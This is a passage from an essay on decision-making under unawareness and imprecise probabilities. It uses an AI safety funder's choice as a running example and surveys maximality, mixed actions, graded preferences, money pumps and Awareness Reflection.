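Whether safety work raises or lowers the risk matters more as the stakes grow. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, spending $100 on it saves a trillion lives if it lowers the risk as they expect, and loses a trillion if it raises the risk by the same amount. A probability function on which harm is only slightly more likely than help would put the expected number of lives saved far below zero. To rule out all such functions, Greaves and MacAskill would need evidence about how safety programmes affect developers, governments and rival companies.

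They liken coarse descriptions to any other shortage of information. DiGiovanni replies in the 2026 summary that someone facing ordinary uncertainty can say exactly which outcomes she is weighing, but someone who cannot describe the outcomes has nothing to apply her values to unless she first makes up a figure for the whole group. The clarifications add that ignoring the catch-all would not solve this problem, because the outcomes she has listed are coarse too. The funder saw this when a slight change in the mix of good futures outweighed her programme's whole benefit.

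### Acting on a best guess

Many critics think the funder should make up the figure. Nate Soares points out that people have to act no matter what they believe, and that any action is a kind of bet. If the funder must either fund the programme or not, her choice will show which option she thinks is better, so she may as well estimate d as carefully as she can.

DiGiovanni accepts having to choose but denies that the choice must express a belief about total consequences. The choice could rest on a promise already made, or on what would help people now alive. If forced to give a single number, DiGiovanni would say "0.002", but that does not make 0.002 a better description of the evidence than a range.

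Another suggestion is to use the midpoint of each range, but the result then depends on guesses about where the ranges end. In the case study, the midpoints give a total of +0.0019, so the control research would go ahead. If the highest value for benevolent human control were 1 instead of 2, and the highest for the other futures 0.5 instead of 1.5, the total would be −0.0006. The total calculated from the midpoints of the inputs can also differ from the midpoint of the final range, and nothing in the evidence favours one method over the other.

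Gregory Lewis defends best guesses by pointing to good forecasters, whose precise probabilities on hard questions about world politics do better than chance. He thinks similar reasoning should produce better-than-chance guesses about which actions are best. This is a serious objection, because if the funder's guesses about d had even a slight tendency to be right, she would apparently do better to follow them than to ignore them.

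DiGiovanni gives several answers. Success in forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to a world with superintelligence, and nobody has yet been able to check such forecasts. An action's total consequences also depend on many quantities at once, so moderate vagueness about each can add up to severe vagueness about the total. Even good forecasters may gain nothing from using more than two decimal places, but far-future comparisons may depend on the third or later ones. The funder's programme, for example, changes the chance of takeover by only 0.001. Intuitions can also be systematically wrong. In one forecasting study by Philip Tetlock, undergraduates did worse than chance.

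The superforecasters greatly underestimated AI progress, which supports the first of these answers. But their errors were in the same direction, and people can correct for that kind of error once they notice it. Nobody has found a comparable way to correct estimates of d.

Michael Dickens, whose essay the competition's judges shortlisted, argues that if unawareness prevents us from ranking AI safety work, it also prevents us from ranking everyday choices. For example, someone about to eat a sandwich might have overlooked some way it could kill her. DiGiovanni had argued that she can ignore this possibility because she understands how food affects the body and because people have safely eaten many sandwiches. Dickens replies that the unknown danger is by definition outside her understanding, and that she has never eaten this particular sandwich. To rely on past sandwiches, she has to assume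 that this one is relevantly similar. An altruist who relies on past attempts to do good makes the same kind of assumption on weaker evidence. Dickens thinks forecasting gets gradually harder from dice to world politics to the far future, with no line between what people can forecast and what they can't.

In the clarifications, DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. The argument requires only that the range be wide enough to make a particular comparison arbitrary. All reasonable ways of filling in the gaps give the same answer for a sandwich, but they give different answers for the far future. The methods ecologists use to estimate unseen species support this reply. With a record of a million sandwiches, none of which had killed anyone in an unforeseen way, someone could use these methods to put a low upper limit on the chance that the next one will. Dickens is right that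 both cases require a judgement of similarity, but for the far future there is no long record to apply that judgement to.

Dickens also argues that a person can have good reasons for a belief without being able to state them. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it, and the funder's feeling that her programme will do good might be reliable in the same way. DiGiovanni answers that a belief can be justified without a formal proof, and that it is arbitrary only if the person has, on balance, no more justification for it than for the opposite. An intuition can meet this standard, but something must have made it reliable. Proofs and counterexamples correct mathematicians' intuitions over years, but nobody receives that kind of correction about the far future.

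The underlying disagreement is about whether the state of mind that representors describe exists. Dickens cannot imagine believing that neither side of the pause debate is stronger and also that they are not equal. He thinks a person who wavers has a single credence that keeps changing as she thinks, and that she can reasonably act on the one she holds when she stops. The extra signatures would then count for something, even if her wavering hides their effect. DiGiovanni thinks the wavering itself may show that she has no reason to stop at one point rather than another. Dickens's essay does not discuss imprecise probabilities any further, so it challenges the motivation for representors more than how they work.

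### Unawareness as unfinished reasoning

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests treating unawareness in general as unfinished reasoning. Suppose a person knows that people who give up beef eat more small animals instead, and that small animals spend more days on factory farms for each calorie they provide. If someone tells her that campaigns against beef may increase suffering on farms, she learns no new fact, only a conclusion she had not yet drawn from what she knew. West argues that a person can estimate how likely she is to change her mind, and stop deliberating once the chance is low enough.

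Let v be her current estimate of how much better one option is than the other. West assumes that she cannot predict whether further thought will raise or lower v, since if she could, she should have changed it already. Let R be the total of the squared changes that she expects from all further reflection. The probability that unlimited reflection would reverse her ranking then has an upper limit:

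P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + (|v| / √R)²)

This follows from Cantelli's inequality, a general limit on how often a quantity can fall far below its average. Suppose the funder starts with d at zero, so that v is 0.0008. If √R is 0.0002, the chance of a reversal is at most 6%. If √R is 0.0008, the limit is 50%, and if √R is 0.004, the limit is 96%, which is almost uninformative. She expects further thought to move d by about 0.001 in the first case and by about 0.02 in the last.

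She can estimate R from how much her view has changed so far. If each new consideration moves her estimate less than the one before, R will be small. West expects this because people tend to think first of the considerations that seem most important to them. A surprise late in the process raises R again, so past sign flips are evidence that more are coming.

Chess programs already do something similar. Stockfish, the strongest of them, searches more deeply when its preferred move keeps changing and stops when it stays the same. In West's example, it switches from a knight move to a bishop move on the sixteenth round of search, switches back on the eighteenth, and plays the knight move after the twentieth.

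A commenter, Pedro Afonso, objected that chess programs judge positions well because they have learned from huge numbers of games, and that they can fail badly in unfamiliar positions. West answered that the inequality holds everywhere, but conceded that the estimate of R depends on past experience being a good guide. If the funder has so far considered only familiar kinds of arguments, her view may have settled before she came close to the consideration that would change it.

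West also acknowledges that the method covers only what a person could work out from what she already knows, and that it does not guarantee a small R. West thinks the most convincing historical sign flips came from missing facts, not missing inferences. If so, thinking for longer would not have revealed them. West counts missing facts as ordinary uncertainty, to which precise probabilities apply. But West's calculation starts from a single estimate, v, and DiGiovanni denies that we can assume one. A person with a representor has a set of estimates, some positive and some negative, and would have to apply the inequality to each.

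Still, the proposal gives the two sides something to measure, namely how much people's estimates of a programme's value change during long deliberation, and whether the changes shrink as West predicts.

### Where everyday ignorance ends

Richard Ngo objects that even fairly simple decisions involve everything the argument relies on, including crude models and overlooked possibilities. If people are not clueless about those decisions, Ngo sees no clear reason why they must be clueless about the impartial good. DiGiovanni replies that cluelessness begins when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This criterion does not establish which real decisions people are clueless about.

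Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, looks for the line with a story about a train whose passengers must get off before their preferences become arbitrary. At the first station, a passenger can press a button that would certainly make humanity vanish. If she thinks extinction is bad, she can see that she should not press it. At the next, she can stop a superintelligence that is trying to wipe out humanity. She has to consider that, without her help, the superintelligence might fail anyway and leave people better prepared for later dangers, much as letting some small fires burn can make a forest less vulnerable to a large one. That seems too unlikely to change her decision.

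At later stations, the attackers are less capable, so an attack is more likely to fail and teach its survivors something. The choices also become less direct. One is whether to persuade the US government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which might take attention away from AI risk or seem threatening to a rival power. The first choice a real person might face is whether to try to persuade the government to take existential risks from nuclear weapons more seriously. One passenger always gets off well before that station, though she cannot say exactly where one should get off.

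Buhler uses the story to separate two conclusions. Unconditional cluelessness is the claim that nobody could justifiably prefer any action on impartial grounds, even in an imaginary case, and the extinction button refutes it. Expansive cluelessness is the claim that nobody can justify such a preference in nearly every choice that people now face. DiGiovanni defends only the second, and has conceded that people might be able to compare some actions if they had far more evidence and better concepts.

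A commenter objected that the button is too easy a case, because its description already includes its long-term consequences. If the button merely had a label reading "guaranteed extinction", the person would have to decide whether to believe it. Buhler pointed to the second station, where the outcome is uncertain and the right choice still seems clear. The commenter replied that the choice seems clear only because we think we can estimate the long-term consequences there too.

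The story does not show that any real choice comes before the line, and Buhler does not claim that it does. But it makes the empirical premise look harder to defend in full, because that premise covers every pair of actions open to anyone, and DiGiovanni models only one kind in detail. The funder needs to know only which side of the line her own programme is on, and that depends on details such as how much it would reassure an AI company's managers. In the release example, an increase of just over half a percentage point in the chance of release was enough to cancel the benefit, so she would need evidence that could rule out an effect that small.

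## Rules for choosing when the probabilities disagree

With d anywhere from −0.01 to 0.01, the funder's total ranges from −0.0012 to 0.0028. She needs a rule for turning that range into a decision, and DiGiovanni's conclusion that she cannot rank her options depends on using maximality as the rule. Some entrants in the August 2026 essay competition accepted the range but rejected maximality. Others argued that maximality ranks more options than DiGiovanni thinks.

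### What maximality allows

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, states the rule in two parts. Write R for the representor and EV_P(A) for the expected value of option A on the probability function P:

A is preferred to B if and only if EV_P(A) > EV_P(B) for every P in R.

An option is permissible if and only if no available alternative is preferred to it.

The rule is attractive because it lets a person prefer one option to another only when every probability function her evidence allows favours that option. Any other rule that compares options two at a time by their expected values will sometimes make her prefer an option that one of these functions does not favour.

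Mogensen applies maximality to a donor choosing between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. But nearly all the difference in expected value comes from long-run effects, such as how a change in population affects the risk of extinction. Mogensen thinks that some reasonable probability function favours the treats, so an impartial donor may give to either charity. Mogensen expects that such a donor need not favour work on AI risk either, since there is little evidence that it achieves its ultimate aims. Mogensen admits that the argument rests on an intuition about how wide a reasonable representor is, and claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out.

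With three or more options, maximality can permit an option that is not the best under any of the probability functions. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) gives an example with a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Range of expected value | Best on some function? | Permitted by maximality? |
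|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | no | no |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | no | yes |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | no | no |

Option 5 beats option 4 under every probability function, and option 1 beats option 6 under every function, so maximality excludes options 4 and 6. It does not exclude option 5, because no single option beats option 5 under every function. However, option 2 beats it when heads is unlikely and option 3 beats it when heads is likely, so at least one of them beats it under each function.

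A stricter rule permits only options that are best on at least one function, which excludes option 5. Mogensen calls this the liberal rule, and statisticians call it E-admissibility. It would probably exclude the Make-A-Wish Foundation too. If a function ranks treats above bednets because saving lives is expected to cause harmful population growth, it should rank family planning higher still. Mogensen is unsure whether any family planning charity is reliable enough for this argument to work. Mogensen also sees it as a drawback that the liberal rule's verdict on two options can change when a third becomes available. For example, option 5 is permissible if either option 2 or option 3 is the only alternative, but not if both are available.

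Another rule, maximin, picks the option with the highest minimum expected value, which here is option 5. If the funder counts doing nothing as zero, then under maximin she should not fund the programme, because its total could be as low as −0.0012. Mogensen objects that rationality surely does not require such pessimism. Maximality and the liberal rule always agree when there are only two options, and both allow her to fund the programme or not.

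### A coin toss between two bets

Elliott Thornley won the competition's first prize with a case in which maximality seems to permit too much. In it, a person is so clueless about a proposition X that her representor gives it probabilities from below 0.01 to above 0.99. She can take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is true, take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. The table shows the expected number of lives saved by each option and by a coin toss between the two bets.

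| Option | X has probability 0.005 | X has probability 0.5 | X has probability 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between the two bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Thornley's first argument leaves out the coin. Neither bet beats the certain life on every probability function, so maximality permits saving just one person. Thornley thinks this would be wrong if only the consequences mattered. If so, the person choosing must be justified in preferring at least one of the bets, even though she cannot expect an idealised version of herself to agree, because ideal reflection might lead her to a probability function on which that bet is worse. This contradicts DiGiovanni's normative premise that such a preference is justified only if she expects her idealised self to share it.

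Thornley's second argument accepts the premise. If the person tosses a fair coin and bets on X if it lands heads and against X if it lands tails, her expected value is the same whatever the probability p of X:

0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50

The coin toss has an expected value of 50 on every probability function, and the certain life has a value of 1, so the coin toss is better under maximality. Thornley calls a commitment to let chance choose between options a mixed action. In general, if an option isn't best on any probability function, some mixed action is better than it on every function. In Troffaes's example, choosing option 2 with a probability of one fifth and option 3 otherwise has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, compared with 2.35 from option 5.

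Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues already proved a version of this result in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003), and illustrated it with two opposite bets and a guaranteed payment. The standard version requires a finite list of options and a representor that is convex (it contains every weighted average of its functions) and closed (it contains its own boundary).

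Convexity matters because without it, an option can be best on no function even though no mixture beats it on all of them. Suppose that the certain option saves 60 lives and the representor contains only two functions, which give X probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. The certain option is best on neither, since on each function one of the bets saves 99 lives in expectation. But choosing between the bets with a fair coin saves 50 in expectation, and a biased coin saves fewer than 50 on one of the functions, so no mixture beats the certain option on both. Adding the functions in between removes the counterexample, because the certain option is best on the one that gives X a probability of 0.5. The boundary matters for a similar reason. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, an option ties for best at one point on the edge of the representor. If the representor omits that point but includes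 others arbitrarily close to it, the option is best on no function, yet no mixture beats it on all of them.

Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose an option that is best on no probability function and permissible to choose one that is uniquely best on some function. No mixture of options can do better than a uniquely best option on every function, because on the function where that option is best, mixing it with anything else lowers the expected value. A person can find such an option by choosing whatever is best on the probabilities she would give if forced to name numbers. Thornley says this takes her almost back to maximising expected value, where she began. A commenter replied that someone with precise credences can believe she has chosen the best option, whereas someone who follows Thornley's rule knows only that she has avoided a forbidden one. Thornley agreed that "almost"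 might have been an overstatement.

The argument does not help the funder while she has only two options, because Thornley's rule permits both. The programme is uniquely best on functions where d is above −0.004, and doing nothing is uniquely best where d is below that. Tossing a coin between them only halves the range.

A second programme could change this. Suppose it pays critics to look for faults in AI companies' safety claims, and it does the most good in the situations where the first programme backfires by reassuring managers. If its listed gain is also 0.0008 but its unlisted difference is −d, a coin toss between the two programmes gives:

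0.5 × (0.0008 + 0.2d) + 0.5 × (0.0008 − 0.2d) = 0.0008

The coin toss is better than doing nothing on every function, though neither programme alone is. Splitting the money between them would work as well, if their effects are proportional to spending. The second programme doesn't have to mirror the first exactly. If its unlisted difference is −kd, the coin toss beats doing nothing throughout the funder's range as long as k is between 0.2 and 1.8. But if its unlisted effects are as uncertain as the first programme's and unrelated to them, both programmes might do harm, and the coin toss could be worth as little as −0.0012. The funder therefore needs to know how the unforeseen effects of two programmes are related, which is difficult when she has not thought of those effects.

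### Objections to mixing

Thornley's rule has practical consequences only if people can tell which real actions are not best under any probability function. As a general test, Thornley proposed comparing an action with slight variants of it. For example, for a $5 gift to the Make-A-Wish Foundation to be the best available action, it would apparently have to be better than giving $4.99 or $5.01, and it is hard to see how reflection alone could lead anyone to believe that.

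A commenter pointed out that the test shows too little, because an action that is never strictly better than its variants might still tie with them for best. For example, an option that saves 50 lives for certain is never uniquely best in Thornley's case, but no mixture beats it on every function. Thornley conceded that the test fails. A person has to ask instead whether reflection could lead her to judge an action at least as good as every alternative. Thornley thinks the answer for the $5 gift is no, but admits that this is much harder to check.

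Clifton, one of the judges, called the argument "really neat" but said it had not yet changed his mind about cluelessness. His main reason, as Aldred and Tremlett report, is that being uniquely best on one probability function is very weak support for an option. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. Clifton is reluctant to let such weak support override other plausible moral views. Thornley replies that the rule covers only impartial consequences, so a person can still weigh it against other moral considerations.

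Augustin, a statistician at LMU Munich, helped to devise two measures of how much of a representor makes an option best. The funder's programme is best when d is between −0.004 and 0.01, which is 70% of d's range. But this is a reason to fund the programme only if she has grounds for giving equal weight to equal parts of the range, and if she had such grounds, she could have used a single probability function instead of a representor.

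Clifton also doubts that anyone must prefer a mixture of two options to a third when neither of the two is better than the third on its own. If the funder's coin selects the first programme, she is again comparing that programme with doing nothing, and she has no more reason to prefer it than she had before the toss. Thornley's counterexample is a person who can give a benefit to either Amy or Bobby, and who may have no preference between them but still think it fairer to toss a coin. Mixing can matter in such a case because it is fairer, but fairness has nothing to do with the funder's choice.

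Thornley also points out an even less intuitive consequence of maximality. In the original case, consider a lottery with a 97% chance of saving nobody and a 3% chance of a coin toss between the two bets. The lottery saves 1.5 lives in expectation under every probability function, so maximality ranks it above saving one life for certain, even though it ranks neither bet above saving that one life and ranks saving nobody below it.

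One commenter suggested blocking such results by adding functions on which the coin is correlated with X, so that the coin toss would no longer save 50 lives on every function. Thornley replied that nobody could come to believe in such a correlation just by reflecting on a fair coin, so these functions do not belong in a set meant to represent a person's beliefs. The commenter answered that the functions might instead represent how the person should choose.

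The difficulty affects other rules too. *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, another competition entry, shows that no rule that always selects either a definite option or definite odds for choosing at random can satisfy three plausible principles together: only the possible consequences matter, relabelling the options makes no difference, and a rational person who can decide in advance how she will choose would keep her usual way of choosing. The proof uses a representor with two probability functions. Under one, option A makes some event certain and option B makes it impossible, and under the other the reverse is true.

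1. Swapping the labels leaves the situation unchanged, so the person must choose A half the time. The event then has a probability of 50% on both functions.
2. Suppose she can hand the choice to someone who picks A 75% of the time, which would make the probabilities 75% and 25%. She must keep the choice herself, and so choose 50% and 50% over 75% and 25%.
3. Now suppose that a coin toss comes first. If it lands heads, she faces the original choice. If it lands tails, the event is certain on the first function and impossible on the second, whatever she does. Choosing in her usual way gives 75% and 25%, while handing the choice to someone who always picks B gives 50% and 50%. She must again keep the choice herself, but this time that means choosing 75% and 25% over 50% and 50%.

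Maximality avoids the contradiction because it often permits several options without selecting one. A rule that gave the funder more guidance could avoid it in the same way, as long as it still permitted several options in cases like the one in the proof.

### Preferences that come in degrees

Magnus Vinding argues that maximality gives too much weight to a single probability function that disagrees with the rest. Suppose that a group of people will be tortured for life unless someone acts, and that the expected effect of acting ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under maximality, doing nothing is permissible. If a tiny piece of evidence then changed the bottom of the range to preventing a nanosecond of torture, acting would become obligatory, even though all the stronger evidence before it had made no difference.

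Because the edges of a representor are vague, the dissenting function's place in the set may also be arbitrary. Another entrant proposed ignoring a small margin at each edge, but this would not help the funder much. To rank the programme above doing nothing, she would have to cut the range of d from both ends until it lay strictly between −0.004 and 0.004, which would discard 60% of it.

Vinding proposes that one option can be better than another to some degree. If option A has higher expected value than B on every function, A is fully preferred. If neither option wins everywhere, the degree to which A is better is:

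(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) / (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range)

If A's expected value runs from −1 to 100 and B's from −100 to 1, the midpoints are 49.5 and −49.5 and each half-width is 50.5. A is then better to degree 99/101, or about 0.98. Under maximality, the two are incomparable if some probability function gives B the higher expected value. Vinding offers the formula only as an illustration and thinks better rules of this graded kind may exist.

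If doing nothing has a value of zero under every probability function, the programme's range has a midpoint of 0.0008 and a half-width of 0.002, so the programme is better than doing nothing to degree 0.4. Vinding recommends acting on such preferences in proportion to their strength, so the funder might give the programme a modest amount and spend the rest on finding out more.

Clifton objected that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the formula's result. In Vinding's example of this, A and B are two actions, and Z is a background that is the same whichever action a person chooses. The columns show expected values under the four probability functions at the corners of a representor.

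| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| A + Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B + Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

A is better to degree 0.5 without the background, but B is better to degree 0.5 once it is added. The background doesn't change the gap between A and B on any function. A is still ahead by 1 on the first and last functions and behind by 1 on the other two. Vinding replies that such reversals happen only where maximality gives no ranking, and that a person might reasonably care about the range of total outcomes.

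This is a serious drawback in the funder's case, because her decision doesn't affect most of what will happen. Suppose that without the programme, the unlisted futures are worth anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Doing nothing then has an expected value between 0.78 and 0.86. If d can take any value in its range whatever those futures are worth, the programme's expected value runs from 0.7788 to 0.8628. The degree to which the programme is better falls from 0.4 to about 0.01, although nothing about it has changed. If the programme has unlisted benefits only where the unlisted futures are worth about 0.5, the top of its range drops to 0.8608. Its midpoint is then 0.8198, below the 0.82 for doing nothing, so doing nothing comes out slightly better under the formula.

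The judges had other doubts. Mogensen praised the essay's rigour but was unsure how to understand degrees of preference, because the question maximality addresses seems to need a yes-or-no answer. Clifton found the idea novel but thought the edges of a real representor were too fuzzy to tell even the degree to which one option is better. DiGiovanni shared this worry and saw no reason to think that the upper end of a range is further from zero than the lower end. Vinding replied that a graded rule would still leave far fewer comparisons undecided than maximality does.

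Adam Elga had already raised a different objection to midpoints in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose the evidence supports a range of 10% to 80% for the chance of rain, but no single figure within it. A rule that uses the midpoint still makes a person value a bet that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. The evidence seems to justify that price no better than it justifies a credence of exactly 45%.

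### Money pumps

Clifton prefers to take the midpoint of the differences between two options instead of the difference between their midpoints. Any shared background then cancels out, and the funder's degree stays at 0.4. But this rule can rank options in a circle. Suppose that on three functions A is worth (0, 0, 0), B is worth (−2, 1, 1) and C is worth (−1, −1, 2). A minus B is (2, −1, −1), whose midpoint is 0.5, so A is better than B. The same calculation makes B better than C and C better than A.

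A person with circular preferences can become a money pump. She trades each option for one she prefers, paying for a trade along the way, until she is back where she started with less money (Gustafsson 2022, *Money-Pump Arguments*). Clifton is not sure that graded preferences have to avoid being circular.

Gustafsson argues that a person who cannot rank two options is exploitable too. Suppose that a trader approaches the funder, who cannot rank the programme against doing nothing and still could not if either cost slightly more. The trader makes four offers in turn, and the first one she accepts ends the bargaining:

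1. Do nothing and pay a small toll.
2. Do nothing and pay two tolls.
3. Fund the programme and pay no toll.
4. Fund the programme and pay one toll.

If she refuses all four offers, she does nothing and pays nothing. She knows the sequence in advance, so she reasons backwards. At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse, because she cannot rank the results. At the third, accepting means funding the programme for free. Refusing might lead her to fund it and pay a toll, which is worse, and could not lead to anything she prefers, so she would accept as a precaution. At the second, accepting means paying two tolls to do nothing, and refusing means funding the programme for free. She cannot rank these results either, so she might accept or refuse. At the first, accepting means paying one toll to do nothing. Refusing might lead her to pay a second toll, and could not lead to anything she prefers,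 so she accepts. She therefore pays a toll to do nothing, which she could have done for free by refusing every offer.

The obvious reply is that she can refuse all four offers. Refusing never requires her to choose something she likes less than the alternative, and because she controls her later choices, she has no need to protect herself from a mistake she can decide not to make. The argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore depends on its principle of precaution, or on the principles from which Gustafsson derives it. The argument also assumes that what is rational at each point depends only on what can still happen. Someone who rejects that assumption can also avoid the trap by making a plan and keeping to it.

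A person who treats options as incomparable can also miss a sure gain. In Elga's example, the chance of rain is between 10% and 80%. One bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. A second bet, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Accepting both guarantees $5. But the first bet is favourable only if the chance of rain is below 60%, and the second only if it is above 40%, so maximality permits a person to refuse each in turn. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people must have precise credences. He rejects the suggestion that someone who refuses the first bet should plan to accept the second, because if she cares only about money, the second bet offers her the same prospects whether or not she has refused the first.

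This is different from accepting a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Schervish and colleagues prove that if maximality requires a person to accept each of a finite set of bets over doing nothing, those bets together cannot guarantee a loss. The same is true of maximin and the liberal rule. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that Dutch-book arguments constrain only a person's credences, not her preferences, so they cannot show that she must be able to rank every pair of options.

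The funder would be in the position of Elga's bettor if someone offered her the two opposite programmes one after the other. Funding both gains 0.0016 on every function, but maximality permits her to turn down each one when it arrives. One reply to Elga is that she should accept the first offer, because that rules out ending up with neither. She can decide this in advance, without settling on a value for d, but she has to know that the second offer is coming and that the second programme's unlisted effects are the opposite of the first's.

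## Choosing now in the expectation of later discoveries

Elga's bettor can plan to accept both bets only if she knows the second one is coming. The AI safety funder rarely knows that much about her future. But she may expect to think of possibilities in the next few years that she cannot describe today, and that expectation can affect what she should do now.

### Expecting a surprise without knowing what it is

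Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, prove that in one standard kind of model, a person who reasons only from the possibilities on her list can never conclude that the list has gaps. To do so, she would have to find a proposition she is unaware of, but she can check only those she is aware of. They think she can reach the conclusion by induction instead. She remembers noticing things she had previously missed, so she expects this to happen again. Other people's oversights also suggest that she has some of her own.

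In Grant and Quiggin's model, a decision-maker's experience supports a claim if the claim was true at some time in the past and she has never found it false. Nobody can find "there are things I am unaware of" to be false, so a single surprise is enough to support it permanently. She cannot infer from such weak support how many surprises remain or whether they will matter. Grant and Quiggin therefore add a rule that lets her treat her list of possibilities as complete when a decision is simple enough. For example, if she has always noticed whatever mattered at least five moves before the end of a game, she can stop worrying about surprises when five moves are left.

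Steele and Stefánsson likewise treat novelty and complexity as signs that we have missed some possibilities. Their main example is solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change, and researchers who work on its governance admit that most of its side effects are unknown.

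A standard decision table has no room for such side effects. Its columns are fully detailed states of the world, and one of them must be true. Steele and Stefánsson change the table in two ways. Its columns become coarse events that later discoveries might split, and it gains a "??" column, like the one in the tenant's table, for whatever the policymaker suspects she has left out. Here is a version with invented numbers:

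| | Cooling as planned | Severe smog | ?? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gain from spraying compared with not spraying | 6 | −2 | u |

The first two columns give spraying an advantage of 0.5 × 6 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.4. If the policymaker still prefers not to spray, she must think that u is below −12, because 0.2 × (−12) = −2.4, which cancels that advantage. Her caution is therefore consistent with maximising expected value. Similarly, a funder who accepts the listed figures for her programme but declines to fund it is acting as if d, the unlisted difference, were below −0.004.

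The method also works within a column. The policymaker can compare "severe smog and everything else as usual" with severe smog in general, and her preference between them will show what she expects from the kinds of smog she can't describe. But if she suspects that every column will need dividing by some factor she hasn't thought of, she has no fully described case to use as a baseline.

We can infer what a person expects of the unknown from her choice, but not whether that expectation is justified. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that a policymaker could rate "??" as bad because the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have been harmful and disruptive in the past. Karni and Vierø, in a 2017 model, instead treat the value of the unknown as a reflection of how much a person likes surprises. That may suit a decision about whether to go to an arts festival, but it is a poor guide to deciding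 whether to change the atmosphere.

### Deferring to a more aware self

Suppose someone is deciding whether to go to the beach. Her credence is 0.4 that it will be sunny, 0.4 that it will be cloudy and 0.2 that there will be some other weather she has not thought of. (It is mist.) If she expected that identifying the missing weather would make her more confident of sun, she should be more confident already. Her later self will be just as rational and well informed, and will also have thought of more. Steele and Stefánsson call this principle Awareness Reflection. With P for her present credences and P⁺ for a set of credences she might have later, it says:

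P(A | her later credences are P⁺) = P⁺(A)

Her present credence in A should therefore equal the average of her possible later credences in A, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She can apply this rule without knowing what she will discover, as long as she has a view on how it might affect her credences in propositions she can already state, including the catch-all.

Steele and Stefánsson defend the principle with a Dutch book argument. Let Q be the proposition that her later credence in sun will be 0.4. Suppose she gives Q a probability of 0.5 but violates the principle, because her present credence in sun given Q is 0.6. A bookmaker sells her three bets at prices she considers fair:

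| Bet | She pays | She receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $100 if Q is true and it is sunny |
| 2 | $30 | $60 if Q is false |
| 3 | $10 | $20 if Q is true |

She has paid $70. If Q is false, she gets $60 back and loses $10. If Q is true, she gets $20 from the third bet, and her credence in sun is now 0.4. The bookmaker then offers her $40, which she now thinks is a fair price, for a promise to pay him $100 if it is sunny. If it is sunny, her first bet pays the $100 she owes him, and if not, she owes nothing. Either way she has received a net $60 and lost $10.

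The argument applies only to a person who can assign probabilities to her possible later credences and trusts the process that will produce those credences. She has no reason to defer to a discovery that comes with mind-altering drugs or that turns her into a very different thinker. If the funder's evidence supports only a wide range for d, she may also be unable to give a single figure for what she will later believe about d.

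*Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson 2022) applies the same idea to values. The philosopher Laurie Paul argues that nobody can choose rationally whether to have a first child, because a person cannot know what parenthood is like before experiencing it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she can estimate how a more aware version of herself would value it, partly by observing people like her who have children. The funder should therefore set d to the probability-weighted average of the figures she might later settle on. If she sees a one-in-four chance that she will later put d at −0.02 and a three-in-four chance that she will put it at 0.004, she should set it at −0.002 now, which halves the programme's expected gain to 0.0004.

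Awareness Reflection conflicts with Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that old probabilities keep their ratios, over what a person may plan. Suppose the funder expects that further discoveries will leave the catch-all at 0.2 but change her other credences in one of two equally likely ways:

| | Now | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| AI takeover | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
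| Odds of good future to takeover | 9 to 1 | 19 to 1 | about 5.7 to 1 |

The averages match her present credences, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection. But she is certain that the nine-to-one odds will change, which Reverse Bayesianism forbids. Someone who plans to keep every old probability constant while splitting the catch-all satisfies both rules. Steele and Stefánsson see the conflict as another reason to doubt Reverse Bayesianism, since their Dutch book argument supports only Awareness Reflection, the weaker rule.

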